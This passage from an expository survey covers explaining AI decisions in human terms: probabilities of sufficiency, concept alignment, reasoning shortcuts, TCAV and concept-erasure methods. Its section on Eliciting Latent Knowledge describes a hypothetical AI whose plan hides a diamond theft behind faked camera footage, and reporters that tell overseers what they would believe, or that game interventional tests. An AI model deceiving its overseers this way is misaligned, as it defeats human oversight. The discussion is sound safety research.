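Her own file settles her background facts, so every answer for her is a plain yes or no. For a group, or for a person whose background remains uncertain, the answer is a *probability of sufficiency*: the probability that changing a concept would have produced a different outcome, given what was observed. In symbols,

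P(Y = y′ under do(X = x′) | X = x, Y = y),

where x and y are the values that actually occurred, and x′ and y′ are the alternatives.

For example, a lender might have 80 applicants without steady jobs. Twenty have another source of income and 60 do not, and half of each group have high debts. The lender approves only the ten who have other income and low debts, so it refuses the other 70.

- A steady job would have been enough for all 70. Its probability of sufficiency is 1.
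- Sixty of the 70 have low incomes. A high income would have been enough for the 30 of them with low debts, so the probability is 0.5.
- Forty of the 70 have high debts. A low debt would have been enough for only the ten who have another source of income, so the probability is 0.25.

For the applicant herself, the three figures are 1, 0 and 0. A quarter of the refused applicants with high debt would have been approved if they had paid it off. Telling her this would not help her, because her low income puts her among the other three-quarters.

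Bjøru and colleagues calculated these probabilities for their face classifiers in December 2025. In one case, the network had classed a woman in a photograph as young, and they asked whether it would have classed her as old if she had been old. In their causal model, ageing can bring grey hair and glasses, so they generated four pictures of her as an old woman: one with neither, one with only grey hair, one with only glasses and one with both. The network classed the first picture as young and the other three as old. The probability of sufficiency is therefore the chance that ageing would have given her grey hair, glasses or both, which is 0.121 in their model.

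That chance depends on the equation for grey hair. Sex and age could determine whether someone's hair is grey by 16 possible rules, and the researchers allow five of them, with probabilities fitted to the photographs. The rule "never grey" has a probability of 0.774. For a woman whose hair isn't grey yet, the remaining rules give a chance of about 0.07 that ageing turns it grey. The researchers acknowledge that this chance is low because the celebrity photographs contain few grey-haired people. The 0.121 describes how the network would have classed her if she had aged the way celebrities in this collection appear to.

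The group figures depend less on such equations. The test photographs included 1,505 of people without grey hair whom the network had classed as young. For these, grey hair would have changed the output to "old" with probability 0.318. The probability was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. It was 0.814 for men with glasses, but there were only 43 of them. Adding glasses changed the output with probability 0.002.

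The researchers also ran some calculations with less causal knowledge. The middle column of figures below uses only the graph and the data, and gives the range of results across all full models that fit both. The last column ignores the graph and changes one concept at a time.

| Change and new output | Full causal model | Graph and data only | Concepts independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One woman ages, "old" | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
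| All those labelled and classed as young age, "old" | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Young women put on make-up, "attractive" | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The last row concerns women without make-up whom a second network had classed as not attractive. In the causal model, make-up changes how pointed a nose looks and how arched the eyebrows look. Treating the concepts as independent leaves the nose and eyebrows as they were, so it misses part of the effect, and the result falls below the whole range in the middle column. As with the job and the job entry, both figures answer a real question: 0.410 is for women putting on make-up, and 0.353 is for adding make-up to a picture and nothing else. (Concept-sensitivity scores, a common measure that uses no causal graph, ranked the features behind "attractive" differently.)

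The narrow ranges account for only one kind of uncertainty, which is the choice of equations for a given graph. Bjøru and colleagues also warn that the range can stretch from 0 to 1 for rare combinations of facts. Two models that fit the data equally well could then support opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

The graph is open to doubt. A program found which concepts were related in the data, and a large language model was used as the expert to set the direction of the arrows. The researchers added some constraints by hand, such as independence between age and sex. One arrow runs from gender to smiling. The researchers defend it as shorthand for a longer chain through social expectations, but concede that it might come from how the photographs were selected.

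The image generator is the other weak point. The researchers checked by eye that it changed only the intended concept. It also treats age as either young or old, so it can make a person who is nearly old look younger even when age is supposed to stay fixed. The pictures for glasses went through the same generator and almost never changed the network's output, so generation alone doesn't make the network classify people as old. Something specific to the grey-haired pictures does, and their poorer quality may account for part of the 0.318.

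### Turning a graph into sentences

All of these calculations produce sets of facts and numbers, which someone still has to turn into a sentence. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that writes the sentence directly from the graph. The example is a patient called Hans, aged 93, whose mobility is 26.2 when the average is 35.6. In the graph, age affects food habits and health, food habits affect health, and health affects mobility.

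1. Compare the value in question with the average. Hans is below it, which makes "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" a valid question.
2. Take each direct cause, and check whether its own departure from the average pushes in the observed direction. If it does, write "because". If it pushes the other way, write "although".
3. If there are several direct causes, attach "mostly" to the one with the largest effect.
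4. Repeat for the causes of each cause, until the arrows run out.

The resulting explanation for Hans is that his mobility is poor because his health is poor, and his health is poor mainly because he is old, although he has a good diet. The algorithm determines only that a value is below average, so a person has to decide whether to call it "bad", as with mobility, or simply "low", as with a fuel tank.

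The sentence reads well, and the word "although" shows that his food habits were helping him. A list of importance scores would show only that they matter. But the loan example shows a weakness in the algorithm. All three of the applicant's facts push her score down, so the algorithm would use "because" for each, with income and debt tied for "mostly". It doesn't check whether any change would have altered the decision.

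The algorithm would also leave out the link from job to income, which matters most to her because it is the only reason a job alone would have got her the loan. To avoid repetition, the algorithm doesn't mention that Hans's age affects his food habits, since age already appears as a cause of his health. The loan graph has the same shape, with job in the place of age, income in the place of food habits, and the score in the place of health, so the algorithm would drop the link from job to income as redundant.

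Zečević and colleagues found the sentences good for exposing mistakes in a graph. When a program had learned a wrong graph from data about patients like Hans, the resulting sentence attributed his bad health to his good food habits, an obvious error. The method does not yet handle hidden common causes. The researchers also surveyed 22 people about the causal graphs they had in mind for everyday examples, but did not test whether they understood the sentences.

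### Choosing one short answer

A causal model can supply a dozen causes for a decision when a person wants only one. We can rule out many of them by considering the foil and what the hearer already knows, and more by considering what usually happens. Miller recounts an example from the philosopher Hesslow, in which a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen was just as necessary as the cigarette, but other barns have oxygen too and don't burn down. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that equations alone don't determine what people will call a cause, and adds a theory of what is normal.

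Halpern and Pearl suggest measuring a fact's *explanatory power*. This is the probability, before anyone knows the outcome, that the outcome will occur with this fact as its cause, given that the fact is true. Among the 80 applicants, all 60 with low incomes are refused, compared with 70 of the 80 without jobs, so low income predicts refusal better. But under Halpern's stricter definition, low income is a cause by itself in only 30 of those 60 cases, so its explanatory power is 0.5. The missing job is a cause of all 70 refusals, so its power is 70/80, or 0.875, which makes it the better explanation by this measure.

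Bjøru and colleagues use a simpler rule, preferring answers with few changes and a high probability. The two aims can conflict. Suppose a steady job brought a high income in only 60% of cases like hers. "You would have got the loan with a steady job" would then be true with probability 0.6. "You would have got it with a steady job and a low debt" would be certain, since that combination scores at least 1 at any income. Someone has to decide how much added certainty justifies an extra condition, perhaps by setting a minimum probability. Bjøru and colleagues leave the search for the best answer to future work. That search will be slow with a large vocabulary, because each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations to consider. Halpern and Pearl likewise admit they have no way to settle the conflict between how probable an explanation is and how much it explains.

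In the original example the choice is easy. The lender could tell the applicant: "We refused you because you have no steady job. With one, your income would have been high as well, and we would have approved you despite your debt." This explanation cites one change that is certain to work, and it includes the link between job and income, which she might not have thought of. If she can't take a job, for example because she looks after a parent, the lender should give her the other cause, her low income and high debt, and warn her that changing only one of them would not have been enough.

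## Why internal variables do not translate directly into users' words

The lender could explain its refusal in plain words because its network uses three facts that the applicant also knows about herself. Suppose the lender now drops the form and trains a new network on six months of bank statements. Nobody defines a job for this network, but the applicant still asks whether a steady job would have helped. The internal representations of such systems may not translate directly into human words (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, 2024).

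### How variables and words come apart

One internal variable can mix several concepts. A *unit*, one of the small elements that make up a neural network, might be active whenever an applicant has an unsteady job or high debt. If the lender labels it "unsteady job", everyone whose debt activated it gets a false explanation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a variable that blends an object's colour with its shape. Someone watching that variable change can't tell which of her concepts it matches.

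A single concept can also be spread across several variables. Most people would describe an object's position by how far across and how far up it is, but a network may store its distance and angle from a corner of the picture. If the object moves from 3 across and 4 up to 4 across and 4 up, the distance goes from 5 to about 5.7 and the angle from about 53° to 45°. Neither variable alone corresponds to "further right", although the two together fix the position exactly.

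Some variables may track a distinction that people have never drawn. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move came from a general pattern on the board for which people still have no concept. That is a guess, but they also cite firmer evidence from chess, where researchers extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. Conversely, people sometimes have a concept that the system doesn't represent.

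Some researchers expect these gaps to close by themselves, because larger models trained on more data have come to share more human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will widen as systems come to outperform people. But better performance need not widen the gap, since a program can also outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster and to more cases. Hewitt and colleagues argue more convincingly that no human concept explains why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's response.

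A variable and a word can also overlap without covering the same cases. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model, now known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues warn that the name can lead people to assume the unit matches what they mean by sentiment. It probably differs in systematic ways that nobody has worked out.

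Users may disagree about what a word means. A loan officer may call a job steady only if the contract is permanent, while a freelancer who has had the same clients for ten years calls hers steady too. A variable that matches the officer's usage will still mislead the freelancer. Marconato and colleagues mention the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need but a patient may find meaningless. They add that training labels usually come from existing collections, so the people who supplied them may have used a familiar word differently from the person receiving the explanation.

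### A label that agrees 89% of the time

Suppose an analyst finds a unit in the bank-statement network that seems to stand for "unsteady job" and checks it against 1,000 applicants.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady job | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Steady job | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The label and the unit agree for 170 + 720 = 890 applicants, or 89%. This figure overstates how well they match, because most of the agreement comes from the 720 people with steady jobs and an inactive unit. Even a unit that was never active would agree with the label for 75% of applicants. The actual unit is inactive for 80 of the 250 people with unsteady jobs, nearly a third, and the label is wrong for 30 of the 200 people for whom the unit is active.

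Suppose the unit really responds to irregular pay dates, and the network refuses exactly the 200 applicants for whom it is active. Of these, 30 have permanent jobs but live on commission. Another 80 applicants are temporary workers whose agency pays them on the last Friday of every month, and they all get their loans. If the lender tells everyone it refuses "you have an unsteady job", the 30 will know the explanation is wrong. The other 170 have no reason to object, because the statement is true of them. But if one of them finds a permanent job on commission, the network will refuse them again because their pay dates are still irregular.

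A closer match would not show what the unit does in the decision. If the network multiplied the unit's activity by zero before using it, the table would look the same, but switching the unit on or off would never change a decision. The table would also look the same if an active unit made approval more likely. Because the table holds only observations, the analyst has to intervene on the unit to find out what it does. Otherwise, users may assume a causal effect that nobody has shown.

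### Why correct behaviour does not settle the translation

Another way to check a translation is to see whether it leads to the right results. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this idea into a definition. Their example is an unknown function that receives two numbers about a picture of a digit and returns 1 or 0. The proposed translation is that the first number means "it is a one", the second means "it is red" and the output means "it is even". For a picture with the values (0, 0), there are two routes to an answer in words:

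- Run the function, which returns 1, and translate the result as "even".
- Translate the inputs as "not a one, not red", and let the user conclude that the digit, a zero, is even.

Write m for the function, h for the user's own reasoning and τ for the translation. The function is interpretable to this user if both routes lead to the same place for every input x:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

Mathematicians draw the two routes as a square of arrows and say that the diagram *commutes* when they agree.

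Nobody can check every input, because even a picture of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues therefore propose checking a much smaller set of concepts that summarize the input. A deeper problem is that several translations can still pass the same test.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car. A network identifies two concepts in the camera image, "pedestrian" and "red light", and a written rule stops the car if either is present. The network is trained only on whether the car should have stopped, not on which concepts were present, so it could swap the two and the car would still stop when it should.

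| On the road | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Action with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Both | both | both | stop |

The car acts correctly every time because the rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation would be that there was a red light.

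The swap is one of many such errors. A clear road must produce neither concept, or the car would stop unnecessarily. Each of the other three scenes can produce "pedestrian", "red light" or both, since any of these stops the car. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of assigning the concepts achieve a perfect score, but only one is correct. Researchers call the other 26 *reasoning shortcuts*.

A shortcut becomes harmful when the rule changes. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, a 2023 paper, describes a hypothetical ambulance that reuses the learned concepts but may ignore red lights in an emergency. Because the concepts for pedestrians and red lights are swapped, the system classifies a pedestrian as a red light and the ambulance drives on.

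Training under both rules would rule out most of the 27 assignments, if the correct action in an emergency is to go unless there is a pedestrian. A red light alone must then stop the car normally but not in an emergency, so it has to register as a red light and nothing else. Any scene with a pedestrian has to register a pedestrian, but it may or may not also register a red light. That leaves two options for a pedestrian alone and two for a pedestrian with a red light, so 2 × 2 = 4 assignments remain. All four detect pedestrians correctly and can be wrong only about red lights in scenes with a pedestrian.

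Labelling the concepts themselves is a more direct remedy. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), the task is to read two handwritten digits when only their sum is known. A sum of 10 fits nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. One labelled picture of each digit is enough to determine which pair is correct, if the other pictures look enough like the labelled ones.

Internal variables can take on even more unintended meanings when the system must also learn the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether the sum of two digits is odd. Its training pictures include no pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one. The system can then score perfectly on them by reducing each digit to 1 for odd or 0 for even and subtracting the second from the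 first. Its variables no longer identify the digits, and it has learned to subtract instead of add, but the error shows only when an even digit comes before an odd one and the answer is −1. The paper shows that the number of such solutions can grow exponentially, and in its experiments the usual remedies often failed.

Explanations may have to keep some ambiguity. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) offers a way to lower a model's confidence in concepts that its training does not determine, without labelling every concept in every picture. An explanation such as "The car stopped for a pedestrian or a red light" is true, though less satisfying than one that names a single cause.

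To fix swapped variable names, Barbiero and colleagues suggest training concept classifiers, finding the word that best matches each variable, and renaming the variable to match. This works if each variable matches one word. In more complicated cases, builders need to define what counts as a match, especially since very flexible translations can make almost any causal model fit a network.

### Turning one knob at a time

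Marconato and colleagues (2023) give a causal definition of when a machine's variable matches a user's concept. They imagine a user with a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. Turning a knob is an intervention, which changes that concept in the world and lets the machine respond. If she can tell from the display which variable goes with which knob, she can give the variable the knob's name.

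The machine's variables are *aligned* with her concepts if each variable M that she is supposed to understand has the form

M = μ(G, N),

where G is one of her concepts, N is random noise and μ is the function that connects them. Every concept in the vocabulary needs at least one variable, and two conditions must hold:

1. As long as G stays fixed, M doesn't change, even if someone forces her other concepts to change.
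2. As G increases, the average value of M always rises or always falls.

The unit in the bank example fails the first condition because it switches on when an applicant keeps her permanent job and only her pay dates become irregular. Being able to change the pay dates alone matters here because, in a town where every permanent job paid monthly, no number of past records would have separated the effect of pay dates from that of having a permanent job.

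A unit that is active for both very low and very high incomes meets the first condition, because it depends on income alone. It fails the second, because a user who sees it active can't tell whether the applicant is poor or rich. Duplicate variables are not a problem. For example, a machine can store a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the same name fits both variables.

A good match with labels is also not enough to meet the definition. In one case that Marconato and colleagues describe, researchers trained variables to match labels for the shape and size of a small figure in a picture. The variables should have contained no information about the figure's position, but a second program could use them to predict, better than chance, which corner the figure was closer to. This violates the first condition, even though the variables matched their labels.

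Applied strictly, the conditions would rule out the network that stores positions as distances and angles. Marconato and colleagues therefore allow groups of concepts to match groups of variables, as long as the user can foresee how the variables in a group will change. She probably could not do this for a group that combined nose shapes with the colour of the sky. No formula can determine what a particular person can foresee, and they leave that to user studies.

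Concepts can also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob should change the machine's variables for both. But the user turns only her own knobs and never sets the machine's variables directly. If the machine reads temperature and colour from separate parts of its input, both variables can be well named, yet setting the temperature variable won't change the colour variable. A lender's network could likewise have well-named variables for jobs and incomes that aren't connected. Ruling out such cases requires a *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one in which matching interventions on both give matching results.

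The definition is hard to apply because it requires changing one human concept at a time in realistic inputs and knowing which concepts the particular user has. It also covers only whether a name fits a variable, so a perfectly aligned variable may still play no part in the decision.

### When people can't check the labels

All these remedies assume that somebody can tell when a concept is present. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a system that represents facts its users can't see. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organization.

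In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a fake picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but people who see only the footage will approve the plan.

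The researchers would therefore like to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions in ordinary words. They can train it only on cases that people are able to judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
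- The *human simulator* takes the footage and the actions and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Footage shows | In the vault | Direct translator's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Empty stand | No diamond | No | No |
| Diamond | No diamond, fake picture | No | Yes |

The training cases all come from the first two rows, because nobody can supply reliable labels for the third. Both reporters get every training answer right, so the answers don't favour the translator. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

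A few labelled pictures could help with the similar problem of the car's swapped concepts, but here people mislabel exactly the cases that would separate the two reporters. The bank could face a mild form of this problem. Suppose its network detects signs that an applicant's employer is about to close, but a loan officer who sees the same statements would call her job steady. A concept classifier trained on officers' opinions may then label her job "steady" even though the network refused her because it was at risk. Where records of who lost their jobs exist, they would make better labels than opinions.

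Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator than the simulator. One was to penalize complexity, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator only needs a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, and for a large enough predictor the translator becomes more complex than the simulator. Penalizing computation time seemed more promising because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, although that advantage may vanish if the training questions are easy for the simulator.

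The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and described a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

One of the prize-winning ideas is to test the reporter with interventions. The test starts with the reporter's answer to a question, such as "Is the diamond there?", and finds the smallest change to the predictor's variables that reverses it. It then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation and puts other questions to the reporter, and a person judges whether the new answers are consistent. If the diamond is gone, for example, a scale under it should read zero. A translator should pass because the change affects the variables that actually represent the diamond.

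The centre's counterexample is a reporter that normally simulates a human but also checks one small part of the predictor for tampering. When that part changes, the reporter interprets the change as a coded description of a scenario and answers as a person imagining that scenario would. Changing this part requires a smaller edit than changing everything connected with the diamond, so the search for the smallest change selects it, and the answers look consistent. An interventional test can therefore fail if the same flexible program both defines the interventions and interprets the results.

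These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of any way it could fail, however unlikely. They model both the predictor and the person as networks of variables linked by probabilities, and acknowledge that real systems will be messier. The argument shows that correct answers on checkable cases do not guarantee correct answers elsewhere, but it does not show how often trained systems end up as human simulators.

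The same doubt applies to asking a language model directly. EleutherAI's page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes some variation on this as the most common approach to finding out what a model knows. Christiano and colleagues point out that as these models become harder to understand, it will be less clear whether an answer describes what the model represents or only predicts what a person would say.

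The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* avoids translating everything. It aims to distinguish cases where the predictor represents the diamond as staying in the vault from cases where it represents the diamond as only appearing to stay. A warning that the usual reasons for a prediction are missing would be useful even if nobody could put the new reasons into words.

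## Explaining in a vocabulary fixed in advance

Many of the systems that people want explained are already in use, and nobody is going to retrain them so that their variables match somebody's words. Anyone who has to explain such a system can choose the words first and then look for them in the system:

1. Collect the concepts that explanations may use.
2. Train a concept classifier to detect each one.
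3. Find out which concepts make a difference to the output.
4. Check that the list is long enough to account for the output.

This works if a classifier can detect "steady job" from many internal variables together, even if no single variable represents that concept.

### Where the words come from

The vocabulary can come from the users themselves. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) asked graduate students to play two altered versions of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, pushing carried a smaller penalty once the player had turned on a switch. In the other, pushing from a pink cell carried an extra penalty. Afterwards the students listed the facts, or concepts, they thought mattered for particular actions. Six students listed 25 concepts for the switch game, and seven listed 38 for the pink-cell game. The researchers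 kept 18 and 32 of these, mainly the ones that occurred often enough in play.

The students' lists included the switch and the pink cells, the facts that later explanations needed. But each game had only one unusual rule, so this is little evidence of how complete such lists would be for a harder task. Supplying all the words and examples would also tire any one user, so Sreedharan and colleagues suggest building a shared list for each task.

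A dictionary gives wider coverage with less work. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) started with about 13,000 of the most frequent words in a large collection of photo captions. They removed near-synonyms and words without a clear meaning of their own, such as "the". They also removed words too similar to the network's possible outputs, since the word "ship" doesn't explain why the network classed a picture as a ship. This left 1,500 words, which they cut to between 150 and 300 for each network.

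Experts can supply the words too, and say how they relate to each other. An entomologist identifies bees by features such as dense hair on the hind legs. Other entomologists will understand an explanation in these terms, but a beginner may first need to see what such hair looks like.

### Detecting the words

A concept classifier usually learns from labelled examples. Sreedharan and colleagues could label theirs automatically, because a short script can check the game's state to see whether the player is on a ladder. On average, their classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. A lender would need people to label examples of a concept like "steady job", because no script can read it from a bank statement, and those people would sometimes disagree.

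High accuracy can also hide failures on rare concepts, just as 89% agreement overstated how well the "unsteady job" label fitted. This may have happened in Sokoban, where the researchers used every sampled state without a concept as a negative example.

Canizales and colleagues avoid labelling by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns each picture or caption into a list of 512 numbers, and matching pictures and captions get similar lists. To find the direction that stands for "harbour", the researchers put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a sketch of a harbour", and average the resulting lists. They then fit one linear formula that converts the internal variables of the network they want to explain into CLIP's numbers, and another that converts CLIP's numbers back.

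The conversion can distort the concepts. In one check, the researchers measured how strongly "wings" registered in a network called VGG19, before and after converting its variables to CLIP's numbers and back. The strength should have stayed the same, but it rose from 0.003 to 0.33. However, the check is hard to interpret, because the classifiers registered horns far more strongly than wings in all three networks, even though the researchers had chosen pictures with wings and without horns. Either the labels in the table are swapped or these classifiers are poor.

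### Finding an unmet condition

Sreedharan and colleagues' method explains why an agent didn't follow some other plan. The method works however the agent stores its knowledge, as long as a program can use that knowledge to simulate what an action would do in a given state.

Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and take a key, at a total cost of 20. A user proposes a foil, which is to walk left instead of jumping. In the simulation this fails, because the figure walks into the skull. The program then looks for a *precondition*, a fact that must hold for the action to work:

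1. List every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed.
2. Sample other states by taking random steps from the states in the plan or the foil.
3. Whenever the failed action works in a sampled state, strike out every listed concept that is absent there too. The action can't require something that was absent when it worked.
4. After a set number of samples, report a concept that is still on the list.

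Here is how this might go with four candidates and two samples:

| State | No skull on the left | On a ladder | Holding the key | On the top platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the skull, moving left fails | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Top platform, moving left works | present | absent | absent | present |
| Lowest level, past the skull, moving left works | present | absent | absent | absent |

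The top-platform sample rules out the ladder and the key as candidate conditions, and the lowest-level sample rules out the top platform. The program reports that moving left requires no skull on the left, and that this condition was not met. "No skull on the left" is a candidate because the researchers add the negation of every concept to the list.

If "no skull on the left" had been missing from the vocabulary, the list would have been empty after two samples, and the program would have reported that its words were insufficient. This is an advantage over a surrogate model, which has to attribute every effect to some concept in its vocabulary.

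The list can be empty even when no word is missing. Suppose a door opens for anyone who has a key or a pass. It will open in some samples without a key and in others without a pass, so the program will rule out both concepts, even though the user knows both words. Sreedharan and colleagues show that compound concepts such as "a key or a pass" solve this problem, and a program can build them without asking the user for more information. But 20 concepts form 190 pairs, and each added candidate might survive by chance. Their experiments included negations but no other compounds.

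A surviving concept can also be the wrong one. The program tries the action in each state, but it only observes which concepts hold there. It never removes the skull while keeping everything else the same. Any other fact that holds in every sampled state without a skull on the left will also survive.

Some foils work but cost more than the agent's plan. Suppose the user proposes attacking the skull, a high-cost action the researchers added to the game. The program finds the lowest cost of an attack in any sampled state with a skull on the left, and reports that such an attack costs at least 500. That is enough to explain the agent's choice, because its whole plan costs 20. For longer foils, the program looks for a small set of concepts at each step that together push the foil's minimum cost above the plan's cost. If even the full vocabulary can't do this, the program again reports that its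 vocabulary is insufficient. The "at least 500" figure is uncertain, because the samples may have missed a lower-cost case.

### How far to trust the surviving concept

Classifier errors can make the simple version of this search fail. In Montezuma's Revenge, some classifiers missed concepts that were present, so the program struck out the correct precondition and ended with an empty list. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore give each candidate a probability of being a precondition and update it whenever the action works in a sampled state.

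If a concept is a precondition for an action, it must be present every time the action works. If it is irrelevant, it should be present about as often as in any other state, with frequency p. Each time the action works with the concept present, the odds that the concept is a precondition therefore grow by a factor of 1/p.

Suppose a candidate concept starts with a probability of 0.5 and is present in a fifth of all states. Three such samples raise its odds to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 1, a probability of 0.992. Common concepts gain much less. The rarest concept in the Montezuma tests was present in 0.05% of states, so its negation was present in 99.95%, and 100 samples would raise the negation's probability only to about 0.51.

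The same reasoning handles mistakes by the classifiers. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time and its concept is present in 80% of states. The action works, but the classifier reports that the concept is absent. If the concept is a precondition, this report must be wrong, which has a probability of 0.01. If the concept is irrelevant, the probability of such a report is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. The candidate's probability therefore falls from 0.5 to about 0.05. A second such report would lower it to about 0.002, which is below the researchers' cut-off of 0.01, so the program would drop the candidate.

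Besides testing the explanations on users, the researchers tried the method on four foils in Montezuma's Revenge and three in Sokoban, and it found the correct fact every time. The Sokoban cost explanations had average probabilities above 0.99. But for one Montezuma foil, the correct concept had a probability of only 0.511. The concept was present whenever the action worked, but it was so common that this was weak evidence. The program chose it because it had eliminated every other candidate after about 100 samples. An appendix gives a mean of 0.5044 for the three foils on that screen, which is impossible if 0.511 was the lowest value, but both figures are close to 0.5.

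Sampling rarely eliminates a very common concept, even when the action does not require it. If the true precondition had been missing from the vocabulary, an irrelevant but equally common concept could have been the last one left, with about the same probability. The program would then have given a false explanation instead of reporting that its vocabulary was insufficient. This could not happen in the Montezuma tests, because the researchers had written the vocabulary themselves and made sure it covered these failures.

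The calculation uses only states in which the action works. It ignores states in which the figure walks left into a skull and fails, which are better evidence. If the action failed in every sampled state with a skull on the left, that would strongly support the explanation.

Someone also has to decide how confident the system must be before it shows an explanation. A minimum confidence of 0.6 would have suppressed the correct answer in this case. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest setting the minimum by weighing the harm a wrong explanation would do, including the loss of users' trust.

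The probabilities depend on simplifying assumptions. In the experiments, the researchers treated concepts as independent, although the students had often described the same thing in different words. They also assumed that irrelevant concepts are as common when an action works as they are otherwise. When they checked this in the Sokoban switch game, the two frequencies differed by at most 0.018. A similar assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 0.11.

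All these explanations describe the agent's model of the game. They explain its choices only if it chooses by reasoning from that model. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it does, but point out that an agent might not, and that users could then trust it too much. The explanation would still correctly compare the two plans according to the model, which may be all someone needs to work out a better plan with the agent.

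### Sensitivity is not sufficiency

Image classifiers have no actions or preconditions, so researchers have needed other ways to find the concepts that matter. One of the best known is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how sensitive an output is to a concept:

1. Choose a layer of the network. Train a linear classifier to separate the layer's values for inputs with the concept from its values for inputs without it. The classifier's coefficients form a vector v, which gives the direction of the concept in that layer.
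2. For each input x, calculate whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the network's score for the output in question. It would if ∇g(f(x)) · v > 0, where f(x) is the layer's values, g is the rest of the network and ∇g is the slope of the score.
3. Report the share of inputs for which the score would rise.

A TCAV score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the output's score for every input. It doesn't measure how much the output's score would rise, or whether the output would change.

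The lender with three yes-or-no facts shows how much this leaves out. Its score was 2I + S − 2D, so we can treat the three facts as the layer. For every applicant, the score rises with a steadier job, higher income or lower debt, so all three concepts get a TCAV score of 1. But the three had very different probabilities of sufficiency for the 80 applicants without steady jobs.

| Concept | TCAV score for approval | Probability of sufficiency |
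|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 1 | 1 |
| High income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low debt | 1 | 0.25 |

In the face experiments of Bjøru and colleagues, TCAV and the probability of sufficiency ranked the concepts behind "attractive" differently. The rankings could both be right, because TCAV is based on a tiny change inside the network and counts a slight effect as much as a large one, while the probability of sufficiency is based on a complete change to a concept, including its effects on other concepts.

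TCAV can help an engineer who wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers the output. But a user who is given the score will probably take a value near 1 to mean that the concept decides the outcome. This mistake would harm a refused applicant with high debt, who would believe that the debt decided the refusal.

### Keeping and erasing concepts

Canizales and colleagues look for concepts that do decide the output. They split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a head, which turns the embedding into an answer. They then erase concepts from the embedding and see whether the head's answer changes. This gives two kinds of explanation:

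- a smallest set of concepts that preserves the answer when the program keeps these and erases all the others
- a smallest set of concepts that changes the answer when the program erases these and keeps all the others

For instance, one network still classified some pictures as ships when the program kept only the concept "harbour". For other ship pictures, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the classification. The embeddings of those pictures pointed towards "bay" and away from "countryside", so the absence of a concept can also affect the network's answer.

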